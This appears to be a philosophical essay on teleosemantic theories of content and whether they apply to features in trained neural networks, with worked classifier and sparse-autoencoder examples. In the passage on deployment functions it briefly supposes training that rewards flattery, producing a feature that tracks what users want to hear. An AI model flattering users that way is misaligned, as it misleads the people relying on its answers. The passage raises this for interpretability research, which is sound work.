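A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. These are usually insects, but a healthy frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Its visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system consumes it by turning the head and releasing the tongue. The main versions of teleosemantics differ over what the signal represents.

Dretske's 1988 version starts from indication, the lawful link he had used to define information. A state represents a condition if selection or learning recruited the state to cause some movement because it indicated that condition. The frog's signal causes snapping, but what the signal indicated when selection recruited it is less clear. A state indicates a condition only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of the condition given the state is 1. If ancestral frogs sometimes snapped at drifting seeds, their signal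 did not indicate insects unless the absence of seeds was one of those background conditions. If there were no seeds, the signal indicated both insects and dark specks. Dretske also held that only learning gives a state the kind of content that explains behaviour, so an inborn reflex would not have it.

Neander kept the idea that perception has informational functions but did not require certainty. On her view, a sensory system can have the function of responding to something, that is, of being caused by it to produce a certain state. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, so its signal represents something small, dark and moving. The signal does not represent nutritional value, because the system never responded to that and so cannot have been selected for doing so. The system also responds to light and to images on the retina, but Neander excluded these because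 the system responded to them as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. On this account, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet does not misrepresent it, but a frog with a damaged thalamus misrepresents an experimenter's hand or its own legs when it tries to catch them.

Millikan starts with the consumer of the signal, the frog's prey-catching system. Its function is to feed the frog, because such systems spread by feeding ancestral frogs. When the signal helped those frogs, it had to correspond to frog food at that place and time for the system to feed them in the way that explains its spread. Millikan calls this way Normal, with a capital letter, to distinguish it from what usually happens. A signal triggered by the pellet is therefore mistaken. The account also gives a reason to deny that the signal represents images on the retina, since those don't feed frogs.

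Other conditions also had to hold, including the presence of oxygen and gravity and the absence of a hungry crow. A common reply on Millikan's behalf is that content includes only conditions specific to the signal, which excludes oxygen and gravity because they are present whether or not the signal occurs. This reply does not exclude the absence of a crow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of producing signals that match such a detailed condition only if it received some information about that condition, and nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infected flies or nearby crows. This answer seems right, but it gives the producer of the signal a role in determining content that Millikan's early writings appeared to deny.

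Papineau holds that the signal represents a flying insect. He agrees with Millikan that content depends on what makes the resulting behaviour succeed, but he measures success by the function specific to the prey-catching system, which is to catch insects, while other organs digest them.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) replaces biological function with the broader task function. A task function is an outcome that a system reaches from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances because of natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's effect on the system's own survival, or deliberate design. An internal state's content comes from the relation that the system exploits to reach the outcome. This relation can be a correlation or a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among things, as distances on a map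 match distances on the ground. In the frog, the correlation that most directly explains successful feeding is probably the one with nutritious flying things, which would put Shea's account nearer to Millikan's than to Neander's.

These contents imply different verdicts when a frog snaps at a pellet, at an insect with no food value, or at a hand.

| Account | What the signal represents | Pellet | Worthless insect | Hand |
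|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Mistake |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Millikan | Frog food | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Papineau | A flying insect | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| Shea | Probably a nutritious flying thing | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show that we get the wrong contents if we define a state's content by what makes the resulting behavior succeed. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red and enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from their only predators, the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf, even if no kimu has ever seen one and even though they would approach a red flag in a crowd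 of snorf. On Neander's theory, it represents red, as Pietroski thinks it should.

Papineau thinks the story sounds convincing because readers imagine the kimu with general-purpose vision like their own. If the state also helped them to find apples or avoid blood, red would explain all these successes, so on his theory too the state would represent red. If the state only ever takes them away from snorf, reading it as a sign of safety is less strange. So how many different uses a state has can affect how closely its content fits its cause.

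### Fly, food or speck?

Fodor thought such disagreements revealed a defect in the whole approach. If all the small dark moving things in a frog's pond were flies, snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would be equally good for the frog. Its ancestors' survival would then give no reason to describe the function one way rather than the other. But which snaps are errors depends on the description, so the disjunction problem would return.

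The standard reply is that two properties can always occur together even if only one of them makes a causal contribution. Hearts that pumped also thumped, but only the pumping contributed to their spread. This answers Fodor's general point about properties that go together, but it does not settle the frog's case, where both properties contributed. Neander illustrated the problem with an antelope. A gene changes the shape of the animal's haemoglobin, which increases its uptake of oxygen, which lets it live on higher ground, where richer pasture improves its health. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Likewise, the frog's signal helped by responding to a dark speck, which helped the frog catch an insect, which fed it.

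Papineau accepts that there is a chain and looks for a principled place to stop. The frog gains nothing from an insect that it catches but does not swallow, or swallows but cannot digest, so the signal might seem to represent stomach filler or a source of nutrients. He once concluded for this reason that its content was indeterminate, but changed his mind after considering how biologists divide a body into parts. We can explain feeding as catching, swallowing and digesting without mentioning the signal. We need to mention it only when we explain how the catching system works, so its content depends on what that system is for. This is a good reason to exclude stomach filler, but a weaker reason to exclude Neander's dark speck, which comes earlier in the chain. To exclude the speck, Papineau relies on his prior view that content depends on success rather than causes.

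Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, suggests that teleosemanticists could stop looking for a single content, since a state may have several at once. Each content specifies one respect in which the present occasion can resemble those on which ancestors succeeded. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet is right that there is a speck and wrong that there is an insect. The signal is a better indicator of specks, but snapping makes more sense if there is an insect. A scientist explaining how the frog processes images would therefore prefer the speck content, and one explaining how frogs feed would prefer the insect content.

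Even if the frog's signal has several contents, the frog's history rules out others, such as the first moon landing. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, similarly argues that what selection favoured is often vague or ambiguous, but only within fairly narrow limits. Bergman admits two difficulties. First, the core of the theory as he states it also allows the signal to represent an image on the frog's retina, which hardly anyone believes it does. Second, past successes fit artificial descriptions, such as "an insect before a certain future date or a pellet after it", as well as they fit natural ones, so he has to assume that some resemblances are more natural than others. That assumption is reasonable, and many other theories need it, but it does not follow from selection.

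It is also harder to accept that a belief or sentence has several contents than that a frog's internal state does. Most people would say that the belief that there is food in the fridge has one content, apart from any vagueness in the words. Bergman expects teleosemantics to give this result, but leaves the defence of that claim for another occasion.

### Swampman

If content depends on history, then something without a history has no content. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance and forming an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Davidson's friends would notice no difference between the two. But no process of selection produced Swampman's brain, and nobody copied it from Davidson's. According to teleosemantics, the parts of that brain therefore have no functions, so Swampman has no beliefs.

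Many people find this incredible. Defenders reply that we can be misled when something looks designed. Dretske imagined that a storm in a junkyard assembles an exact replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on the fuel gauge does not move with the amount of fuel in the tank. He argued that the gauge has not failed at anything, though we may want to call it broken, because nothing ever gave it the job of measuring fuel. Swampman's resemblance to a person may mislead us in the same way.

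Millikan and Neander have also argued that intuition is the wrong test. People could tell water from other liquids long before they knew that it was H₂O, and many philosophers hold that a liquid with the same look and taste but a different composition would not be water. Likewise, if representation is a natural kind whose underlying nature is historical, Swampman's states only resemble representations. This reply means that Swampman alone cannot refute the theory, but it does not support the theory either. Support for the theory depends on how well it explains the representations of ordinary creatures.

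The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that consciousness makes the defence harder. Many philosophers think that a person's experience at a given moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman could have a sensation of red, and it would presumably seem to him that he was seeing something red, which looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that Swampman would be conscious at all. Teleosemanticists who are unwilling to deny this have to explain how something can seem to him to be so when that seeming is neither true nor false.

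We can keep much of Papineau's account without its appeal to a history of selection. Papineau compares teleosemantics with success semantics, Frank Ramsey's 1927 idea that a belief's truth condition is the circumstance in which acting on it would satisfy the person's desires. If we can say what Swampman wants without mentioning selection, his beliefs could have content from his first moment. But we would then need a different account of malfunction and of what makes a desire a desire for one outcome rather than another.

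### Is a function enough for truth?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in books published in 2013 and 2017, accept that natural selection gives animals internal states for keeping track of things, and that these states can fail, but they deny that such states are true or false. On their view, a frog's signal guides its tongue towards certain things without representing them as being a certain way, and content that can be true or false depends on social practices in which people make claims. They call the difficulty of getting from tracking to such content the Hard Problem of Content.

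In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) find two requirements in this objection. The first is that a contentful state can be true or false. The second, intensionality, is that it presents its object in a particular way, so that someone can think of a man as Mark Twain without thinking of him as Samuel Clemens. They argue that teleosemantics meets the first requirement and doesn't need to meet the second.

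Suppose a theory defines content by taking a natural correlation and adding that some state has the function of maintaining it. Mann and Pain concede that a critic can fairly ask why this makes the state true or false, when it seems to add only that the correlation is useful. They think Dretske's and Neander's theories are open to this question, although Neander offered a defence. Millikan's theory, however, does not start from a correlation like the one between smoke and fire, which holds whether or not anyone uses it. In a signalling system, the producer and the consumer have adapted to each other, and the consumer's response determines which condition the signal has the function of matching. A signal can fail to match this condition. It can also match it by accident, as when a nerve in the frog's eye misfires just as a fly goes past, so a signal's being true is not the same as its producer's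 working well.

Hutto and Myin accept most of this description, including that the frog's visual system signals its prey-catching system, that the signal can fail, and that the norms come from functions. Mann and Pain therefore suspect that the remaining dispute about truth is verbal. That seems fair unless critics can name something else that truth requires.

John Haugeland imagined a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies where it lives are yellow. A certain pattern of red and green stripes sets off the same reaction, though butterflies with that pattern are good to eat. Haugeland argued that we cannot say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because the reaction can only mean whatever sets it off in normal birds. On his view, genuine error requires a commitment to objects that behave consistently, such as a readiness to check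 a colour by other means. Mann and Pain reply that this commitment might itself be a product of selection or learning, and that Haugeland has not shown otherwise. Millikan's theory can also allow every bird in the species to be mistaken. If the reaction helped because it kept birds away from poison, it wrongly represents the striped butterfly as poisonous, though this is not the mistake about colour that Haugeland asked for.

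The second requirement concerns people like Fred, an invented character who reads without much interest that Mark Twain has died. Later a grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a neighbour he was fond of, is dead. This upsets Fred, although both reports are of the same man's death. Mann and Pain explain his reactions by a difference in vehicle, though it would be natural to explain them by a difference in the content of his beliefs. On their account, Fred has two internal structures for one man, and only one of them connects with his memories of the neighbour. His two beliefs therefore have the same truth condition but different effects. Teleosemantics can use this explanation, but it would have an odd consequence for labels, because "Samuel Clemens" could correctly state the content of two vehicles that do very different things. The first requirement is the important one for the content claim,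 however, since the claim is that some of a feature's activations can be errors.

### Descriptive and prescriptive norms

Philosophers often call functions "normative". Teleosemanticists usually mean only that a thing can function properly or malfunction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. This describes the thing and doesn't by itself imply anything about what ought to happen. For example, a virus may have parts whose function is to get it into human cells, but it doesn't follow that the virus ought to get in or that anyone should help it. Teleosemanticists regard this as an advantage, because they want to explain content in terms of natural facts, and Hume warned against deriving an "ought" from an "is". If they are right, calling a frog's signal mistaken only describes it as failing to match the condition it has the function of matching.

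The rules of a practice also prescribe what its participants should do. The crew can fault a bus conductor who rings three times on a half-empty bus, and if he understands the rule, he has a reason to ring differently next time. Hutto and Myin have practices of this kind in mind when they say that full content depends on making claims to others. Whether the norms of such practices are more than functions remains disputed, since Mann and Pain point out that learning and cultural evolution can also produce functions.

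The two kinds of norm can conflict over the same pattern of errors. Nearly all of the vervets' eagle calls might be false, yet a troop that was more careful to avoid false alarms would lose more members, so there is no reason to wish that the monkeys called less often. But a conductor who rang three times whenever there was the slightest chance that the bus was full would be breaking the rule, and the driver could tell him to stop.

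## Does training give features functions?

A vervet's eagle call has a function because earlier calls of that kind helped monkeys survive. A neural network has no ancestors in this sense. Its weights start as small random values (*Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, 2025), and its features form during training, so any selected functions those features have must come from training.

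### One update

Training is a long series of small updates. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the first line of *Anna Karenina* as an example. The model reads "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own" and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how bad this prediction was. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gave "way" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If it gave "way" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11.

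The training program then works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. It does this by backpropagation, an algorithm that, according to *The New Associationism* (2026), finds these slopes for all the weights at once, even in very large networks. Finally, it changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

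Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss, the fraction is the slope for that weight, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. If the slope is 2 and $\eta$ is 0.001, the weight falls by 0.002. The program then repeats this with another random batch of text. This method is called stochastic gradient descent.

The update rule applies to weights and has no term for features. A feature grows or fades because updates change the weights that produce it and the weights through which later layers respond to it.

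### Selection or calculation?

Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as a kind of artificial selection. Arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as do traits that make an animal fitter. They conclude that an arrangement's function depends on its role in lowering the loss. They note that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss, but they doubt that this difference matters to teleosemantics. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also counts gradient descent as selection on a network's weights, and considers the same objection. Randomness does seem inessential. Even if mutations had been biased towards better hearts, animals would still have hearts because hearts pump blood.

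It is harder to say what competes during training. Animals whose hearts pumped better left more descendants, but an ordinary training run has only one network, and each update overwrites its weights, so there are no rival networks to outcompete. Two papers suggest that the competitors are patterns inside the network. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) proposes that gradient steps select features by reinforcing the paths that lead to them. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates the initial variation in the random starting weights, where gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest.

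Garson's theory of function fits this picture well. He holds that a thing's function is the activity that helped it get copied more, or last longer, than others in a population. Critics objected that hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, yet their hardness has no function. Garson replied that the rocks are not a population in the relevant sense, because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting.

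Features in a network affect one another's chances of persisting. The size of an update depends on the remaining error, so once one feature helps the model predict "way" well, other features that could have done the same job gain little. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight then stays large only if updates keep restoring it, and a feature that doesn't reduce the loss tends to fade. This is close to what Garson requires, and it is a better reason to count training as selection than a loose comparison with evolution.

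A critic could reply that the program makes each weight change because of a calculation, before the change has had any effect. That is true, but the calculation depends on what the existing features have just done. For a weight leading out of a neuron, the slope is the neuron's activation multiplied by a number for how the receiving unit affects the loss. If the activation is zero, so is the slope. So, as with a useful mutation, a feature's effects cannot explain how it first appeared, but they can explain why it was kept and strengthened.

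One can also defend functions in networks by appealing to learning, whether or not learning is a form of selection. Buckner mentions learning alongside evolution as a source of functions. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, defend a broad notion of selection that includes operant conditioning, in which rewards make a behaviour more frequent, and the selection among neural connections that underlies it. They want to explain how animals can represent things their ancestors never met. A language model has no evolutionary past, so anything it represents would be new in this sense.

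Landau and Keren recommend Shea's theory for language models because it relaxes the evolutionary requirement. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also rely on Shea. They thought it unclear whether training involves the relevant kind of selection, beyond the many choices people make when they design any artefact. But they suggested learning alone may be enough.

### Three options for a theory

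Dimitri Coelho Mollo was more cautious about learning in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, his abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. He considered whether our best theories of representation apply to current AI systems as they stand, whether they apply after important changes, or whether AI systems need a substantially different theory.

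He thinks the existing theories are unlikely to apply unchanged, for two reasons. Most of these AI systems have no direct causal contact with the things their training data describe, since people produced the texts and photographs. The systems also have not undergone natural selection, and it is unclear whether their training is genuine learning, or the kind of learning that can confer functions.

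A modified theory would have to allow causal links that pass through people, and selection by a process like learning. Its defenders would also have to show that training kept a state because of how the world is, and not merely because of how people represent it. Coelho Mollo finds this option plausible but doesn't think anyone has shown that the changes would work. A new theory might be fruitful, but he warns that it might turn out to be the modified theory if it also relied on causal links and selection, and that otherwise researchers would have less reason to use methods from cognitive science, such as disabling a part to see what it does.

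The change concerning selection looks like the smaller one, since Garson and Shea had already loosened that requirement for reasons unrelated to AI. There is still room for doubt about learning, because an animal acts and is rewarded or not, whereas a language model in its first phase of training only has its predictions corrected. But it isn't obvious why this difference should matter to functions if the corrections determine which features last.

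### What designers and users intend

A bottle opener has a function without any history of selection, because somebody made it to open bottles. Neural networks are artefacts too. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk on an early method for turning words into lists of numbers, Mallory (2023) asked how far intentions fix the functions of such artefacts. Hurshman (2024) argued that intentions cannot fix the functions of an opaque network's parts, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the parts do.

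Iwan Williams disagrees in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026). A system has what he calls a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it to predict the next token. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows about the component.

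Williams's example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. Williams concludes that the minerals had the function of forming those structures. Similarly, a feature could have the function of carrying information about bridges because this helps a chatbot answer questions. The feature would then misrepresent if it failed to carry that information.

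Like Grice's account of meaning, this one relies on intentions, which already have content. This is less of a problem here, because a theory of content in AI systems can leave human intentions to a separate theory. The blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a chain that might connect the two, in which gradient descent optimised the language model, a person optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised the person. Its author, though, doesn't think a theory of meaning has to include this chain.

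Williams prefers deployment functions because they suit the aims of interpretability. Researchers usually want to know how a model's parts contribute to the tasks people use it for now, which may differ from what training rewarded. But they also want to predict failures, some of which come from that difference. Suppose training rewards flattery, and one feature tracks what a user wants to hear. If the feature only makes a factual chatbot's answers worse, it doesn't contribute to the chatbot's deployment function, so on Williams's account it has no function there and cannot misrepresent the user. A safety researcher might still need to know what the feature tracks and when it is wrong.

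On this account, a feature's content can also change while the network stays the same. For example, the same weights could run a tutoring service and a game whose players want convincing lies. Such a change is acceptable if a label is meant to describe a feature's role in a particular product, but awkward if it is meant to describe the network itself.

### Snow or wolf

Even if training gives features functions, we still have to work out which function a given feature has, and the training data may not be enough to determine it.

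Take a simple classifier that separates wolves from huskies. One input, $s$, is 1 if there is snow in the picture and 0 if there isn't. Another, $m$, is 1 if there is a wolf's muzzle and 0 if there isn't. The classifier gives each input a weight, adds an offset $b$ and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_s s + w_m m + b)}}$$

Let $y$ be 1 for pictures that people have labelled "wolf" and 0 for the others. With the same loss as before, the slopes for the two weights are

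$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s} = (p - y)\,s, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_m} = (p - y)\,m.$$

If every training picture has both snow and a muzzle or has neither, $s$ and $m$ are always equal, so the slopes are too. Suppose both weights and the offset start at 0, and the first picture is a wolf in snow. The classifier gives it a probability of 0.5, so both slopes are −0.5. If $\eta$ is 0.5, both weights rise to 0.25. Every later update also changes them by equal amounts.

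Starting from different weights doesn't help. If the snow weight starts at 0.3 and the muzzle weight at 0.1, the gap will still be 0.2 when training ends. The classifier will rely slightly more on snow, but only because of its random starting weights, not because of either input's effect on the loss.

If the classifier's total is treated as a feature, the labels "wolf" and "snow" fit every training picture equally well. Hearts both pumped and thumped, but only the pumping was useful, so pumping is their function. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning about which of two correlated properties of text drives the updates. In the classifier, however, the snow and muzzle inputs contributed equally, so its training history gives no reason to prefer "wolf" to "snow".

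The people who labelled the pictures were looking at the animals, and would have labelled a husky in snow "husky". Their intentions supply a standard for the classifier's answers, but the updates would have been the same if they had been labelling snow.

In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier of this kind. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a logistic classifier on them, using inputs from an early layer of an existing image network. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students said they trusted the classifier.

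Equal slopes can lead to this result if snow fills more of the picture than the muzzle does. Suppose nine inputs respond to snow and one to the muzzle. All ten weights still grow equally, but snow now contributes nine tenths of the total. The table compares this case with the earlier one. The offset is −4 in both, and each weight is 4 in the two-input classifier and 0.8 in the ten-input classifier.

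| Picture | Probability of "wolf", one snow input | Probability of "wolf", nine snow inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Husky on grass | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Husky in snow | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Wolf on grass | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The two classifiers are equally good on pictures like those in training and differ only on the exceptions. The second classifier's training history supports the label "snow", because most of the reduction in loss came through the snow inputs. On a theory like Neander's, in which a state's content depends on what it was selected for responding to, the feature is correctly active for a husky in snow, even though the classifier is wrong by the standard of the people who wanted a wolf detector.

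A component can work correctly even when the larger system makes an error. On Williams's account, a snow-detecting component in a wolf detector may help by detecting snow. If it activates for a husky in snow, it has performed its function, and the error arises later, when the system treats snow as evidence of a wolf. A researcher who labelled the component "wolf" would look for the fault in the component instead of in that later step.

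### The model's error or the instrument's?

Unlike the classifier's total, which is part of the classifier, a sparse autoencoder's latent is not part of the model being studied. It comes from a second training run, so if training confers functions at all, the latent's function is to help reconstruct the model's activations, not to detect horses, even if researchers label it "horse".

If the latent fires on a picture of a cow, the model may have represented the cow as a horse, in which case the latent fired correctly. Or the model may have represented the cow correctly, and the latent responded to something else in the activation.

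An invented layer with two neurons shows how this could happen. Suppose the model marks horses with the pattern (1, 0) and cows with (0.2, 1), which is nearly at right angles to it. Later layers check for horses by multiplying the activation by (1, −0.2), entry by entry, and adding the results. The negative number cancels the overlap, so a cow pattern of any strength gives 0. The sparse autoencoder has learned a cruder test for its horse latent, which multiplies by (1, 0) instead, adds the results, subtracts 0.1 and sets negative values to zero.

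| What the model does with a picture of a cow | Activation | What later layers read as "horse" | Activity of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents a cow | (0.6, 3) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mistakes it for a horse | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.9 |

The latent is active in both rows, but the model makes an error only in the second. A researcher who recorded only when the latent fires would count both as misfires of a horse feature. To tell them apart, the researcher has to find out what later layers do with the activation.

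Researchers build sparse autoencoders to learn about models, so by Williams's criterion the latent could also have a different kind of function, that of indicating a pattern in the model's activations, as a gauge indicates the level in a tank. In the first row, the latent would then be wrong about the model but not about the cow, because researchers built it to indicate what is happening in the model.

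### Evidence from the training run

If training gave a feature a function, that function depends on what happened during training, and researchers can recover some of this. Developers often save checkpoints, copies of the weights at different stages. In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues released Pythia, a set of language models with 154 checkpoints each, along with the training text and the order in which it was used. At each checkpoint, a researcher can calculate which passages would strengthen or weaken a feature.

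This evidence is useful only when the data contain exceptions. Suppose that 2 of 100 wolves stand on grass and 2 of 100 huskies stand in snow. In the two-input classifier, a wolf on grass raises only the muzzle weight, and a husky in snow lowers only the snow weight. All four pictures therefore raise the muzzle weight relative to the snow weight for as long as the classifier predicts them badly. A researcher who found that such pictures had shaped the feature would have a reason from its training history to label it "wolf" rather than "snow", which the other 196 pictures would not provide.

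In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Xuyang Ge and colleagues (2025) followed individual features across training checkpoints. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several sets of activations. Most features began to form around a particular point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. They also traced links between the features' development and the model's performance. Such links are closer to the evidence a claim about function needs than a list of top examples is, because a feature that appeared without improving performance would be a poor candidate for a selected function. But we can't tell from when a feature formed which of its correlated causes explains why training kept it. Checkpoints can also show that a feature was already present in the random starting weights, in which case training may have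 kept it but did not create it.

Data ablation means removing part of the training data and training again. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this in 2025 with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, filtering out text related to biological weapons to test whether the models would lack that knowledge. They studied the models' capabilities rather than the functions of individual features. To study a feature, a researcher could remove the pictures of huskies in snow and see whether the new network still had a feature that distinguished wolves from snow. The new network might divide the task among its features differently, so the researcher would first need a way to decide which new feature, if any, corresponded to the old one.

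Ablation cannot help if snow and wolves always occur together, because removing all the snow would also remove all the wolves. Adding wolves on grass instead would produce a network with a different training history, and how that network treats wolves would not show what the first network's feature had been selected to detect.

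## Is a feature in a text-trained model about words, beliefs or the world?

A language model trained only on text learns from what people wrote. People mostly write what they believe, and they believe many things because of how the world is. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the causal chain runs from the bridge to people's beliefs about it, to their sentences, to the model's activations. A feature that covaries with one link usually covaries with the others. So even if training gives the feature a function, it could represent at least three things: patterns in the use of words, human beliefs, or the bridge itself.

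### What word counts contain

In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that we can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears, an idea that became known as the distributional hypothesis. For example, someone who has never seen a halyard can work out that it is a rope after reading that a sailor hauled on the halyard to raise the sail and that a frayed halyard snapped in a gale.

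A common measure of how strongly two words go together is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2 \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w,c)$ is the share of neighbouring pairs in a text that consist of the word $w$ and the neighbour $c$, and $p(w)$ and $p(c)$ are the shares that contain $w$ and $c$ respectively. The mutual information between a feature and a label is an average of this quantity over all combinations.

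Suppose a text contains 1,000,000 such pairs. The neighbour is "toll" in 500 of them and "the" in 60,000.

| Word | Pairs in total | With "toll" | With "the" | PMI with "toll" | PMI with "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 6.6 | 0 |
| tunnel | 800 | 40 | 48 | 6.6 | 0 |
| poem | 2,000 | 1 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

"Bridge" and "toll" would occur together in 0.001 × 0.0005 × 1,000,000 = 0.5 pairs by chance. They occur together in 50, which is 100 times as many, so their PMI is log₂ 100, or about 6.6. "Bridge" occurs with "the" even more often, but only as often as chance predicts, so that pair's PMI is 0. When each word's row has PMIs for thousands of neighbours instead of two, "bridge" is close to "tunnel" and far from "poem".

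Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, learns such facts without building the table. It gives every word a list of numbers called an embedding, uses it to predict the word's neighbours, and adjusts the numbers when it predicts badly. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that one common version of this training pushes the dot product of a word's embedding and a neighbour's vector towards the two words' PMI, minus a constant. Large language models predict the next token from a whole passage, but Coelho Mollo and Millière connect these models' learning to the same hypothesis, since tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors.

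### The case for words

The table depends on bridges only through what people wrote. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, although it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to use some sticks in self-defence, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that it had learned only the form of the language. They defined meaning as the relation between that form and what speakers want to convey, which usually concerns something outside language.

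The bear example is weaker than it was in 2020. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas current chatbots are trained on much of the web, which includes plenty of advice about bears, and they can answer the question. But good advice doesn't settle what a model's internal states are about, because the model might produce it by tracking only what people write about bears.

Mallory developed a version of this possibility for Word2Vec in *Mind & Language*. He applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's, in which the consumer is the step that uses a word's embedding to predict its neighbours. This step succeeds only if the embedding fits the contexts in which the word occurs, so Mallory holds that embeddings describe facts about those contexts. On this view, regardless of what bridges are like, the embedding for "bridge" is wrong if it leads to predictions of neighbours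 that the word seldom has.

Mallory also argues that embeddings are what Millikan called pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once. A vervet's eagle call, for instance, means both that there is an eagle and that the others should look up. An embedding similarly describes a word's contexts and directs the next step to make certain neighbours more probable. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that adding Millikan's claim about simple representations to the core of teleosemantics implies that every representation both describes and directs. If he is right, calling embeddings pushmi-pullyu doesn't distinguish them from other representations, though Mallory's claim about their descriptive content could still be true.

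Mallory's distinction between the content of an embedding and the contents of its features matters more for labels. The embedding for "bridge" is the whole list of numbers. It shares features with other embeddings, such as a high value along some direction that "tunnel" also has. Even if the whole list describes the contexts of one word, the shared direction must represent something else, if it represents anything. Mallory adds that when one embedding changes into another, the content changes in a corresponding way. In a well-known example, the step from "France" to "Paris" is roughly the step from "Italy" to "Rome". A researcher might label this direction "capital of", but if embeddings describe contexts, it leads from the contexts of a country's name to the contexts of a city's name, not from a country to a city.

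The main objection is that this account fits Word2Vec much better than a modern model. Mallory chose Word2Vec for his talk partly because it is simple, with no fine-tuning and no attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a passage. Word2Vec gives "bridge" the same embedding whether the passage is about dentistry or San Francisco. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that, in tasks resembling made-up languages, a model followed instructions that depended on relations between the meanings of verbs, which simple co-occurrence of tokens does not explain well. It adds that the model was still following a prominent statistical pattern in natural language. This is evidence against the narrowest version of the words reading, on which features represent which tokens occur together, but not against a broader version.

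In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant defends one such version for whole models, treating them as philosophers of science treat scientific models. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which its makers construct, and that people mostly use the model to generate fictitious members of that class. A chatbot's account of the bridge would then be an invented example of a good answer.

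### The case for beliefs

A model first learns to predict text, in a phase called pre-training. Its makers influence what counts as appropriate mainly after this, when they fine-tune it, often by having raters compare answers and training the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that features represent co-occurrence statistics in a model that has only been pre-trained, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in the text and the raters' judgements.

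There is a good argument that features shaped by raters' rewards are about people's beliefs. Suppose that raters reward the answer "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital. If Canberra were not the capital but everyone still thought it was, the raters would give the same reward and the weights would change in the same way. If Canberra were the capital but the raters thought it was Sydney, they would reward the wrong answer. So the features that training keeps depend most directly on what the raters believe. This view would also answer an older complaint. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) argued that language models of the time were tied too closely to patterns in text and too loosely to the desires, goals and beliefs that people express through words.

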